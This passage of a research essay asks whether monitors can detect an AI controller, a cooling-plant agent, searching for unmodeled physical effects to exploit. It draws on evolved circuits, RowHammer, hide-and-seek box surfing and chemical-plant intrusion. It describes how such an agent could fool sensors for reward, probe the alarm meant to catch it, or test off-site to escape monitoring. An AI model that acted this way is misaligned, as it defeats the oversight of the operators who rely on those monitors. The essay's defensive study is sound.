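The last row shows a problem for a probing flag. The controller could confirm in a single trial the trick that would be most useful to it, a pattern that lowers the reading by two degrees.

The search could take longer than the bound, which assumes that the agent knows how large the effect would be and what a normal reading looks like. The plant's ordinary records may already supply the normal reading, but if the agent had to pair every trial with a new comparison reading, it would need about 1,800 pairs to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. An agent that fixed the number of trials in advance, instead of stopping when the evidence was clear, would need about 2,165 trials. Kaufmann and colleagues note that for very small error rates, fixing the number in advance requires four times as many trials.

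The agent may also have many candidate patterns to try. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (2019) shows that an agent may need only enough trials for one good option to confirm that something works, but must test every option separately to conclude that nothing does. *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (2025) gives the corresponding sum of trials for Gaussian noise. With twelve patterns and an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a lucky agent might finish in about 900 trials, but ruling out all twelve would take at least 10,800, or almost four days.

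But an agent doesn't need to be 99% sure before it acts. In the made-up example from the first section, routine control is worth 10, and the trick is worth 100 if it works and −20 if it doesn't. The two choices break even when the agent gives the trick a 25% chance of working, so it would start using the trick while still thinking it would probably fail. Going from 5% to 25% takes only about 1.85 nats of evidence. If the effect is real, the agent would gather that much after about 370 trials on average for an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, or about 4 for an effect of 1 standard deviation.

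These figures are all numbers of readings, though, and a reading taken during ordinary work provides as much evidence as one from a deliberate test. If the drive uses the pattern 900 times in a normal month, the agent can meet the bound without running any trials, but if the drive never uses it, each trial provides no evidence and the bound is infinite.

### What the agent may already know

The easiest way for an agent to avoid experimenting is to have read about the effect. A language model's training data can include drive manuals, papers on electromagnetic interference and accounts of hardware attacks such as RowHammer. An agent trained on these texts learns general facts, such as that switching currents can disturb sensor cables, but is less likely to learn which cable runs beside which drive in a particular building.

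That difference supports the first premise only if the agent cannot look up the local facts. Suppose a maintenance ticket records that sensor 14 reads low whenever drive 3 is in quiet mode. Reading the ticket could easily raise an agent's belief in the coupling from 5% to 50%. In the made-up example, the agent would then use the trick at once, because 50% is above the break-even point of 25%.

How the controller was trained also matters. A controller trained in a simulator cannot have learned an effect that the simulator omits, but one trained on the real plant may have found it before anybody turned the monitor on. A controller copied from another site with the same equipment and layout may also have found the effect already.

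### Learning by watching

An agent that starts out ignorant may be able to wait for someone or something else to vary the input. If the drive automatically changes its switching pattern when it overheats, the sensor reading will jump each time. The air in an aisle cannot cool by two degrees in an instant, so an agent that noticed the jumps would have good reason to suspect the drive. It could also watch a technician run a repaired drive through its modes.

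Unintended effects can carry information to somebody who only listens. Schneier (2024), in *Side Channels Are Common*, quotes a study which found that the built-in microphones of ordinary PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from the computer's own calculations. The leaked signal often survives in audio recordings and internet calls, even after compression, so an attacker can analyze it from far away without running any code on the machine. This shows that somebody can use a leak passively, but discovering one that way is harder because the observer has to work out which sounds go with which calculations.

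Passive learning works best when the input being studied changes often and for reasons unrelated to the output. If the plant's switching pattern changed only with server load, the agent would struggle to separate the pattern's effects from those of the servers' heat. It might then have to change the pattern itself or wait a long time for an exception.

### How far can calculation go?

A sufficiently capable agent might need very little data because it could calculate the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known case for this in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes pictures at one bit per second. Humanity has ten years to study each one, and gradually works out the physics of the universe they come from.

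Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He accepts that there is a limit on what anyone can learn from data, since one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks this limit is far above anything humans have achieved.

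titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, replied that an apple on a webcam is the wrong kind of evidence. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each of them billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the laboratory, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially made torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air. Nobody runs an experiment like that by accident.

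The webcam would show the apple accelerating downwards, but many theories predict that. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could pull on everything equally. To prefer Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to imagine an enormous off-screen mass. titotal adds that the apple and the grass in his own illustrations are computer-generated, so no amount of thought could recover real gravity from them.

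The trial bound helps to clarify the two writers' disagreement. An image may contain millions of bits, far more than it takes to write down the equations of general relativity, but the evidence per trial depends on how differently two theories predict what the camera will record. For gravity between apples, that difference is minute. In ten seconds without wind, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other. If the webcam could locate an apple to within a millimetre, it would take some five trillion ten-second videos, or 1.6 million years of footage, to reach 99% confidence that the apples attract each other.

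titotal has the better of the argument about deducing the laws of nature, at least on the strong reading he attacks. If Yudkowsky meant only that the superintelligence would think of the equations, he may well be right, but merely thinking of a hypothesis is not enough to exploit it. titotal also acknowledges that a real AI would not be nearly as constrained as the one with the webcam. A deployed agent can begin with every physics textbook ever written.

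Such an agent already knows electromagnetism, but it still lacks the local facts. The voltage that a drive induces in a cable depends on the distance between them, the shielding and the cable's grounding, and even its sign may be uncertain. If the coupling raised the reading instead of lowering it, the controller would waste power by trying the exploit. Calculation is therefore most useful for deciding what to test. With accurate drawings of the building, it might replace the test, but drawings are often wrong about details such as cabling.

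### Luck

An agent can also find an exploit by accident. An agent that weighed its options, like the one in the made-up example, would not try the trick without first learning more about it. But many learning systems take some random actions, and a reward-driven controller repeats whatever happened to earn reward. Its log might show the odd pattern once by chance and then more and more often, without any series of tests. Similarly, engineers who used simulated evolution to design electronic circuits have ended up with circuits that relied on physics nobody had modeled.

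Such a controller does learn by acting, so the second premise is literally true of it. But it took none of its early actions to gain information, so none of them counts as probing. An accidental discovery also becomes more likely as the number of controllers grows. If a single controller has a 1% chance per year of hitting on the pattern, the chance that at least one among 500 independent plants does so in a given year is over 99%. If the controllers share what they learn, one such accident is enough for all of them to learn the pattern.

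### Can designers keep the agent ignorant?

The case for passive learning assumes that the agent receives informative data, which designers can partly control. Dalrymple, who wrote the first thesis of ARIA's programme, argued in *Side-channels: input versus output* that designers can completely prevent a computation from learning about its surroundings. He concedes that it is very hard to stop information from leaking out of a computer, since an outside attacker can use an accurate clock, a microphone or a magnetic sensor, but he thinks leaks into it are much easier to prevent.

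A deterministic function, if the computer evaluates it correctly, gives the same result for the same input on any machine, wherever it is. An AI that consists of such a function therefore cannot respond to the room's temperature or the building's wiring. In the trial bound, this means every hypothesis about the surroundings predicts the same internal states, so the evidence per trial is zero. The AI can learn only from its inputs and what it infers from them.

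Dalrymple sets two conditions. First, the AI's inputs must be just as likely in a very different universe, such as one where minds made of organosilicon had built the AI. Games of Go that the AI plays against itself would meet this condition, as would a simulation of randomly shaped objects obeying Newton's laws, but large collections of web text would not. Second, the AI must run in a sandbox, a confined environment with error-correcting memory and no clock, network access, randomness or other source of unpredictability. Dalrymple says neither condition is met by default.

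One reader pointed out that computers round their arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1. If a machine adds up a list by dividing it among eight processor cores, the AI could potentially infer this from the rounding errors. The treatment of very small numbers, infinities and negative zero provides a little more information. Dalrymple replied that binary floating-point arithmetic is a natural choice that alien engineers would probably make too. He expected at least 10% of alien computers to share our special treatment of very small numbers. If so, that feature gives the AI at most 3.3 bits of information about where it is. He agreed that designers should filter out some details that vary between manufacturers.

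A reader called redex raised Spectre, a family of attacks in which a sandboxed program reads data from outside its sandbox by exploiting the processor. Dalrymple answered that these attacks need a clock or some other unpredictable service, which a deterministic sandbox would not provide. A further reply called this circular, because a program might build its own clock from a hardware flaw. For instance, it might estimate how long an instruction takes by counting the memory accesses needed before RowHammer flips a bit.

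Another reader observed that cosmic rays and other hardware faults break determinism, and that error correction only makes them rarer. Dalrymple cited rates of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours and estimated that training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours, which works out to between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults for the entire run. Even if a few faults occurred, he argued, they would be almost perfectly random and would reveal nothing useful about life on Earth.

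Dalrymple's argument seems sound for facts about biology or psychology, which are what he wanted to protect. It is weaker for facts about the hardware itself, because an agent might learn those from rounding errors and memory faults. It offers no protection once the agent is running a cooling plant, because a controller needs sensor readings to do its job. Designers can still use part of the idea by training the controller in a simulator and keeping wiring diagrams and maintenance tickets away from it, so that it has to discover more of the local facts on site.

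### How current models do in unfamiliar worlds

The theory does not establish how well real agents experiment. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven language models in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws of motion. In one world the force between particles periodically reverses, and another contains invisible matter. In each of up to 16 rounds of experiments, a model chose where to place particles, how fast they should move and when to measure them, and the simulator returned their paths with a little noise. The model then had to explain the law in words and write a program that predicted new paths. To pass, it needed a prediction error below 10% and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

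Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% when one success in five attempts was enough. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% and 36.4%, and the best open-weight model passed 4.5% and 9.1%. These results came out in May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so current models can probably pass more of the worlds.

Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures to too little experimenting. Two runs by Opus 4.7 in the world with the reversing force illustrate this. In the successful run, the model noticed that the particles' velocities were oscillating, measured them over much longer periods, and found the law after four rounds. In the other, it guessed early that the force simply fell off with distance. It then measured over shorter and shorter periods, during which the force hardly changed, and confidently submitted the wrong law. More measurements like these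 would not have helped, just as more readings at a constant fan setting would not reveal b.

In a separate condition, the simulator placed the particles at random and the model only analyzed the results. The two leading models did better when they chose the experiments themselves, but the open-weight models performed about the same either way. Deliberate experiments therefore seem to help a capable agent when the laws are truly unfamiliar, which supports the second premise.

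The pass rates may still understate how well an agent could exploit an effect. In one world, Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, predicted new paths almost perfectly but described the wrong law, and scored only 0.5 for its explanation. Predictions that accurate would be good enough for a controller, which can use the sensor trick once it has learned that a pattern lowers the reading, even if it is wrong about why.

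ARIA ran its own tests in June 2026. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built Albert, a system in which copies of a language model take different roles, such as proposing theories and carrying out experiments. Albert explored five virtual worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five hidden rules and three to six instruments. A run could last up to 24 hours, and Rowstron and Chadha counted the best of three.

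With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal ones. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those fields had some rules that no model found.

In a second test, Albert had to design a material by setting 40 parameters, using noisy measurements, and lost points for each experiment after the first 15. Among the versions that could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and produced the best materials, while GPT-5.4 ran about 35. How much probing a monitor can observe may therefore depend heavily on the model. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2025) found that in simple tasks most models already choose actions almost as informative as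 the best possible ones. They did much worse when they had to combine lessons from many linked trials, unless the researchers prompted them to summarize what they had seen. As models get better at combining these lessons, they should need fewer experiments, which would give a monitor less to observe.

Perhaps the most relevant result from ARIA was accidental. In early runs, Albert could see the logs of previous attempts, and some agents tried to read them instead of running new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha did not regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but they had to isolate each run to keep the test valid. A controller with access to years of a cooling plant's operating records could likewise read those instead of experimenting.

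### Which effects force a search?

The two unmodeled effects in the cooling plant differ in whether an agent can learn about them from ordinary records. Each time a fan starts up, it passes through any resonant speeds below its normal speed. If the controller can read a vibration sensor, it can find the resonances in those records, and the second premise fails. But the records contain nothing about the effect of a switching pattern that no drive has ever used. The agent can learn that effect only by trying the pattern, unless it has seen a description of the coupling or can calculate it from accurate drawings.

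Both premises are therefore most likely to hold for undocumented effects that depend on local details and that normal operation never triggers. They would be even more likely to hold for new fundamental physics, but an agent is unlikely to encounter any at everyday energies. The first premise is weakest for mass-produced hardware, because once somebody publishes a flaw in a common memory chip, every agent trained on the publication may know about it.

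Even when the agent has to search, the search may be too short to give much warning. Finding the two-degree pattern could take one trial, which would itself be the exploit. A flag for probing would give a longer warning if the same two degrees came from twenty drives that each shifted the reading by 0.1 degrees. Testing the drives one after another would take at least 180 trials, or an hour and a half.

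Before they switch the controller on, engineers can check whether a command stayed constant throughout the records that the agent can read. If it did, the agent cannot have learned the command's effects from those records. The engineers would have to check the full command, including details that their world model ignores, such as the switching pattern. They could also withhold old logs that show more variation than the controller needs, though the controller might then run the plant less efficiently.

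## How were unmodeled effects found in the past, and what traces did the search leave?

We can use theory to work out when an agent has to search, but we need recorded cases to see what real searches look like. In two well-documented cases, evolved electronic circuits and a simulated game of hide-and-seek, an automatic search came across an unmodeled effect during its assigned work. For RowHammer and attacks on chemical plants, people ran deliberate tests before they could use the effect, so a monitor that flags probing would at least have had something to detect.

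To compare the cases, imagine that each search left a coarse log, containing only the quantities that the designers thought worth recording.

### A circuit that used its own silicon

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate designs, then builds the next generation by recombining and randomly altering the better ones. Thompson scored every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. He used a corner of 100 cells, configured by 1,800 bits.

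The task would be easy with a clock, but he didn't provide one, and he allowed no components outside the chip. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought no arrangement of the cells could do it.

Engineers normally treat such a chip as purely digital. In their model, every cell outputs a 0 or a 1, and cells influence each other only through the wires between them. Thompson explains that using all of the physics would mean solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Designers therefore divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, but his genetic algorithm had no such restrictions.

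The algorithm ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each, and each test took five seconds. The about 250,000 trials took two to three weeks and covered a negligible share of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible configurations. The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last occasional spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

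The finished circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Electromagnetic coupling is also how the fan drive in the cooling example disturbs a sensor cable.

The circuit also depended on local conditions. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but made errors when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the best design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance, so the second search was about one-fiftieth as long as the first. An agent that has learned an exploit at one site might likewise need only a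 brief search to adapt it to another.

A log of designs and scores would have shown 250,000 circuits, with the best score slowly rising. The algorithm had no beliefs about the chip's physics and ran no trial in order to gain information. Because every trial was part of the job and also revealed something about the silicon, a monitor for probing would have had to flag all of the trials or none.

A residual monitor could have done better with a good enough instrument. Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output throughout. By generation 220, after about 11,000 trials, the best circuit's output carried a ripple faster than the chip could properly switch between 0 and 1, which the digital model cannot account for. This was more than nine days before the output looked perfect. But the score used only the total voltage over each half-second tone, so the ripple would not have appeared in a log of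 scores.

Earlier attempts scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, and they failed. The finer score rewarded tiny improvements, which let the algorithm gradually reach a working circuit. A cooling controller's reward for saving power is similarly fine-grained, so it could lead the controller to an exploit in small steps, without any deliberate experiment.

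### A radio that nobody asked for

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar experiment with ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The aim was to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, at 25 kHz without capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of that frequency.

Transistors are very unlikely to start oscillating by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, to get the search started. Some circuits earned high scores without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to pass for stable oscillation. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

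A log of scores would have listed these circuits as successes. Somebody discovered the mistake only by examining the finished circuits with an oscilloscope and finding a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. This evidence was in the circuits themselves, so finding it did not require a record of the search.

In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that used the oscilloscope's connection as a path to ground and stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. Some evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. A monitor physically connected to the system, as the oscilloscope was, can therefore add an unmodeled effect that the agent may come to depend on.

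Bird and Layzell also report that the evolved oscillators failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance one would expect in the real circuits. A design that works in reality but fails in the model must rely on something the model leaves out or gets wrong. Engineers could check a cooling controller for this by replaying its commands in the world model. If the real plant saved much more power than the model predicted, they would have a reason to investigate, whether or not the controller had ever probed. Ordinary inaccuracies in the model would also produce such gaps, so the check would need a tolerance, like any other residual monitor.

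### Surfing on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) ran a far longer search in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers earned one when they saw a hider. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so or for exploring.

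After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when off the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it. OpenAI's own account, *Emergent tool use*, describes strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

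The 380 million games, at 240 steps each, come to about 91 billion steps. A cooling controller that acts every 30 seconds would need roughly 87,000 years to take that many steps. An undirected search of this size is practical only in simulation, where Baker and colleagues could run 132 million games in 34 hours. Their agents are therefore a better guide to what can happen during training than to what a single controller might do on site.

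The case also differs from the evolved circuits in what the designers had missed. They had written the simulator, so its code contained every rule the agents used, but they hadn't realized what those rules allowed. A verifier that examined every possible game would have found box surfing. The coupling between cells in Thompson's chip was absent from the digital model, so checking against that model could not have revealed it.

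Baker and colleagues kept a coarse log of how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked. When surfing began, box movement during the main part of the game rose only slightly. The agents had been moving boxes since they built their first shelters, so a small increase would hardly have looked alarming. Baker and colleagues point out that such statistics are ambiguous, since the total distance a box moves doesn't show its direction. The reward was no better as a signal, because a team can discover a new skill without its reward changing much.

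The hiders' response may have left a plainer trace. They learned to lock every box before building a shelter, so the number of locked boxes rose. In a real plant, the first visible sign of an exploit might similarly be another part of the system compensating for it, such as another controller working harder to cool an overheating aisle.

In a separate comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents that earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar states, which is the closest thing in their work to deliberate probing. These agents moved the boxes a lot when the researchers defined "unfamiliar" by box positions alone, but much less when the definition also covered rotation and velocity. The researchers conclude that, in complicated environments, somebody has to choose the interesting variables by hand. Designers of a probing flag would have to make the same choice before knowing which variable the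 exploit would involve. The agents that discovered surfing had no reward for novelty, so a test for curiosity would not have flagged them.

### RowHammer, in the laboratory and on the victim's machine

In RowHammer, repeated access to one memory row disturbs neighbouring rows. People found and developed it through deliberate experiments. Since the first demonstrations in 2014, manufacturers have added defences and researchers have kept testing them.

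Jattke (2025) shows in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* how much work these tests involve. Manufacturers introduced Target Row Refresh with DDR4 memory. The chip detects heavily used rows and rewrites the rows beside them before any bits flip. Many engineers thought this had solved the problem until researchers bypassed it. Jattke and his coauthors then built a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates and tests many access patterns, and found patterns that defeated the protection on both Intel and AMD machines. They later worked out how the protections in newer DDR5 chips operate and defeated them on every SK Hynix device they tested. Because the cause is a physical property of the memory cells, Jattke doubts that anyone will eradicate RowHammer soon without fundamentally changing the technology.

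This long, separate learning phase took place on the researchers' own equipment, so a monitor on somebody else's computer would have recorded none of it. An attacker who reads the results still has to learn some facts about the target machine, such as how it arranges data in memory, but most of the search is already over.

Even a fully informed attacker has to access the memory in an unusual way, which a defender can detect. ANVIL, a software defence, uses the performance counters already in processors to look for memory rows that a program accesses abnormally often, then refreshes the neighbouring rows to restore their charge. It stopped all the RowHammer attacks known at the time. On a standard set of ordinary programs, it had a false-alarm rate below 1% and slowed the machine by about 1% on average.

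These encouraging figures may be the best evidence that a monitor can distinguish the use of a physical side effect from ordinary work. But ANVIL does not have to determine whether a program is trying to learn something. Testing for RowHammer and attacking with it both require a very large number of accesses to the same few rows, so counting accesses catches both. ANVIL's designers could choose what to count only because they already had a model of the effect, and a probing flag would have to do something similar without one.

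An operator who knew nothing about RowHammer might still have noticed something odd before 2014. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, so a program that rereads the same data does not normally go back to the memory chip each time. Hundreds of thousands of accesses to one row within a few hundredths of a second would have looked strange to anyone counting them. It is harder to say whether anyone would have investigated, since the program might have been badly written.

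ANVIL also has a blind spot. Some devices read and write memory directly, and the processor's counters do not include those accesses.

The trace may also be getting smaller. *LAD IXOC* (2025), which proposes a RowHammer detector, explains that flipping a bit takes fewer accesses as manufacturers pack memory more densely, so detectors have to count more accurately. The attack once took hundreds of thousands of accesses. In *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses*, Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025) plan for a threshold of 1,024 in the near future and 128 or fewer after that. At 1,024, a single test would need less than a hundredth as many accesses as it once did, and many more ordinary programs would come close to the threshold. The decline may be slower than people feared, though. Jattke and his coauthors measured two DDR5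 devices and found them about as vulnerable as DDR4.

### When the alarm gives something away

Bostancı and colleagues found another problem, which would also apply to a probing flag. When a RowHammer defence refreshes a row, other programs have to wait for the memory, sometimes for more than a microsecond. One program can cause this delay by accessing a row often enough, and another can detect it by timing its own memory accesses. Two programs that are not supposed to communicate can therefore use the delay to do so.

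In a detailed simulation of a computer, the researchers built two such channels, which carried 38.6 and 48.6 kilobits per second after allowing for errors. At the lower rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about seven milliseconds. A program could also spy on others without their cooperation. It could work out which website a browser was loading by watching when the defence activated.

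The two defences that the researchers simulated are optional in DDR5, and not every machine uses them. Jattke found that one of the two was not used by any of the three Intel and AMD processors he tested. The simulation is therefore more a warning about systems people may soon build than a description of today's computers.

One remedy is to refresh rows on a fixed schedule, whatever the programs are doing, so that the timing reveals nothing. In the simulation, this slowed the machine by 7% at a threshold of 1,024 accesses, and by much more at lower thresholds. Another remedy, randomizing when the defence acts, cut the channel's capacity by 86%. At a threshold of 64, the machine ran 9.2 times as fast with randomization as with the fixed schedule, but a little information still leaked.

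Suppose a cooling plant had an alarm to detect experiments, which switched the plant to its backup controller whenever the main controller tried an unusual fan pattern. The main controller could see that it had lost control, so over several occasions it could experiment on the alarm itself and learn which patterns set it off. The engineers could hide the alarm from the controller for a while, but they would have to let a suspicious search continue during that time.

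### Learning a chemical plant

Much of what an intruder needs to know after taking over a factory's control computers is true of only that site, which in some ways puts her in the opposite position from a RowHammer attacker. *Remote Physical Damage 101* (Larsen, 2015) describes attacks on physical equipment as "unexpected physics". Larsen jokes that when he announces he has full control of a process and somebody tells him to blow it up, he has to ask for a few weeks. He needs the time because, as *What You Always Wanted and Now Can* (Krotofil and Larsen, 2015) explains, an intruder who cannot steer the process towards the result she wants can do only limited damage.

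Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking the pocket book*, studied this with a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and adhesives. The simulation has 26 variables that a controller can set and 43 that it can measure. The designers of real plants' safety systems assumed, for example, that locked gates would keep intruders away and that components would fail independently. Somebody who can send commands to several components at once breaks both assumptions. The designers therefore didn't account for an adversary, but the plant's engineers may already know the physics that she uses.

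The intruder learns in two ways. First, she can learn a lot from documents such as engineering diagrams, instrument lists and regulatory filings. Krotofil and colleagues describe spying campaigns against industrial companies going back to at least 2006, including malware that collected details of connected equipment and sent them to the attackers without trying to control anything. Flagging unusual commands would not have detected any of this activity.

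But an intruder can't learn everything from documents. No diagram can show exactly how long a disturbance takes to travel down a pipe, and diagrams can be wrong. Even in the simulated plant, the researchers found that one inflow controlled a different pressure from the one in the documentation. Some of the plant's behaviour was also unintuitive, because a change in one place could come back through recycled material or heat. To learn these things, the intruder has to disturb the live process and observe the response, which Krotofil and colleagues call "a great chance for the defenders to notice the attackers".

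That sentence is the closest these cases come to the argument for a probing flag. But it is the judgement of people who have attacked such systems, not a measured detection rate.

The number of tests depends on how much the intruder needs to know. If she changed one variable at a time, she would need at least 26 tests to see what every control in the simulated plant does. The equipment responds differently at different temperatures and flows, so she would have to repeat many of those tests under other conditions. This helps explain Larsen's figure of a few weeks.

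A coarse log might show little of this. A list of alarms could have stayed empty, because the researchers planned the attack to avoid setting off the operators' alarms. A full record of commands would have included changes that no operator had ordered and that served no purpose in production. Defenders would still have to find those changes among much legitimate activity, since engineers repair and adjust a working plant all year.

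### What an AI agent's search might look like

None of the people or programs in these cases faced a probing flag. We know about the cases because somebody noticed the effect and published it. An intruder who learned how a plant worked and was never caught would not appear in this record, so we cannot use the record to estimate how often a search leaves a visible trace.

The past cases suggest which agents a flag could plausibly work for. A controller that keeps adjusting itself in response to reward resembles Thompson's genetic algorithm, and its log would contain ordinary variation and a gradually improving score. Engineers would do better to examine the result of such a controller, by replaying its behaviour in the world model or by adding a temperature sensor on a different cable.

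An agent that makes plans and recognizes what it does not know would be more like the intruder in the chemical plant. The language models that explored unfamiliar worlds in DiscoverPhysics, for instance, chose their own experiments before writing down a law. If such an agent ran a cooling plant, its tests might appear in the command log as a distinct series of commands that routine cooling did not require.

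But an agent could also do most of its testing elsewhere, as the RowHammer researchers did. With access to a spare fan drive in a workshop, it could learn which switching patterns produce the strongest interference. It would then only need to find which sensor cable in the server hall picks up that interference. A monitor that covered only the server hall would detect only the end of the search. For an earlier warning, engineers would also have to monitor the workshop and any other site whose equipment or test results the agent could reach.

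Engineers can also make the two kinds of search easier to tell apart by switching off a controller's learning before they install it. Reward on site then cannot gradually train the controller to use an exploit. A controller that can remember and reason about recent readings, as a language model can, may still learn within a single run, but it would have to get its evidence from normal operation or from its own tests. The drawback of switching off learning is that the controller also cannot adapt as filters clog and servers change.

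## Would the experiments show up in what the monitor can see?

An agent that experiments on site sends commands and reads the results. The third premise requires this activity to change the monitor's records. That is far from certain, because designers often use the same coarse model that left out the effect to choose what to record.

### What a coarse monitor can record

In the cooling plant, an experiment could show up in several kinds of record, but each has a weakness:

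| Record | How an experiment could show up | How it could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Fan settings change with no change in server load | The log keeps only the average fan speed |
| Timing | Changes come at regular intervals, or on quiet nights | The log has one entry every 30 seconds |
| Energy | Tests use power that routine cooling would not | The extra power is smaller than the meter's normal fluctuations |
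| Wear | Valves and bearings age faster than usual | Damage takes months to appear, and a short search causes little |
| Departure from the efficient plan | The chosen command costs more than the cheapest alternative | The model predicts the same cost for both |

Large experiments on modeled quantities are easy to see. When Lazic and colleagues explored their data centre, each fan speed and valve opening changed by a random amount every 30 seconds. In steady operation, their controllers seldom changed these settings. Even a simple log of them would clearly show the difference.

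A search through switching patterns is much harder to see. Suppose an unusual pattern makes a fan drive draw an extra 50 watts. Twelve half-minute tests would use 5 watt-hours, which nobody would notice on the meter of a floor that draws a megawatt. Engineers would calculate the departure from the efficient plan as the predicted cost of the chosen command minus the lowest predicted cost of any available command. The result would be exactly zero, because their model predicts the same cost for every pattern with the same average speed.

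The monitor may also miss a sensor response that is available to the controller. To cope with failed sensors, Lazic and colleagues modeled the median of each local group of sensors instead of the individual readings. Suppose five sensors read 23.8, 23.9, 24.0, 24.1 and 24.2°C, and a switching pattern lowers the last one by two degrees. The median falls only from 24.0 to 23.9°C, but a controller with access to the raw readings would receive the full two-degree drop. Medians do make the exploit harder, because a controller judged on them would have to distort three of the five readings to gain much.

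The evidence per trial measures both how fast an agent learns and how fast a monitor can detect the agent. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) connects this quantity to how quickly a monitor's false-alarm probability can fall as observations build up. It also proves that residuals carry as much evidence as the raw sensor outputs, so subtracting the model's prediction loses no evidence. Averaging, rounding and taking medians usually lose evidence that no later calculation can recover.

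Some monitors inject their own signal to expose an intruder. This works against some attacks, but *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) proves that the injected signal does not affect whether undetectable attacks exist. If the existing sensors cannot reveal an experiment, the engineers probably need another sensor or a more detailed log.

### The return channel

An experiment needs both an action and a channel that returns the result. A controller that runs a fan through twelve patterns learns nothing from them if its readings would have been the same anyway.

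Engineers may find it easier to control this channel than to judge the action, because they would have to work out why the controller varied a fan, and it may have had a good reason. They can control the channel by listing the controller's inputs, most of which they connected themselves, and checking whether it needs each one. For example, a controller that sets fan speeds may not need the drive's own current reading, in which case they can disconnect it.

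The temperature readings have to stay, but the controller may not need them at full precision. If the readings scatter with standard deviation σ and the engineers add independent random noise with standard deviation s before passing them on, the controller's evidence per trial for a shift of d falls to

d² / (2(σ² + s²)).

Adding noise of 0.5 degrees to the controller's readings cuts the evidence per trial from 0.125 nats to 0.0048, for a shift of 0.05 degrees and a scatter of 0.1. The controller then needs about 940 trials instead of 36, or nearly 8 hours instead of 18 minutes. The monitor can keep the original readings. But the controller would have to run the aisles colder to allow for the extra noise, and a two-degree shift would still give it 7.7 nats in a single trial.

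Engineers can also watch the channel by storing every reading exactly as the controller received it, along with the full command in force at the time. A monitor could then group the readings by switching pattern and make the same comparison as the controller. It might detect the coupling about as early as the controller did, without having to determine whether the controller was looking for it, and the engineers could then shield the cable. But a full command may have thousands of features, so it is hard to know which ones to group by.

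The list of inputs may be incomplete too. An experiment's result can reach the agent through the reward, a message from another agent or a maintenance report. It can also arrive through a physical effect that nobody considered, as when Bird and Layzell's evolved circuits picked up radio signals through the tracks on their circuit board. Blocking these results does not stop an agent that is confident enough to use an exploit without testing it.

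### A race between learning and detection

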